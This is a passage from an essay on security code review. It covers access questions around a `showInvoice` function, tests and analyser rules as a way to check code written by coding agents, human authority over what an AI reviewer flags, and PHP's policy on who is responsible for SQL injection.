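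A similar question came up in Braz and colleagues' experiment with the logged password, where one participant noted that the danger depended on how "[the access] to the logs differs from access to the database". If many more employees can read the logs than the database, the code exposes passwords to people who should never see them. A reviewer would have to ask how the company runs its systems to judge how serious the problem is.

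A specialist reviewing an online shop that used `showInvoice` would therefore start by asking its owner who may see which invoices. Customers should presumably see only their own, but the owner also has to decide what support staff, former employees and companies that share an account may see. The specialist can then turn the answers into tests, such as logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice, and into an analyser rule like the one for `invoices.find`.

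This also makes better use of scarce reviewers. A specialist can't read every change that coding agents produce, but the tests and rules will apply to all of them. An AI reviewer could help by listing the questions the code leaves open, as long as someone with the authority to answer them does.

PHP's maintainers have written down some of their rules. Under their policy, for example, a programmer passing unchecked input to the database function `mysqli_query()` is not a vulnerability in PHP. A website that does this may be open to SQL injection, but the website's developers are responsible for fixing it. Without the policy, a reviewer could correctly describe the attack and still report it to the wrong people.
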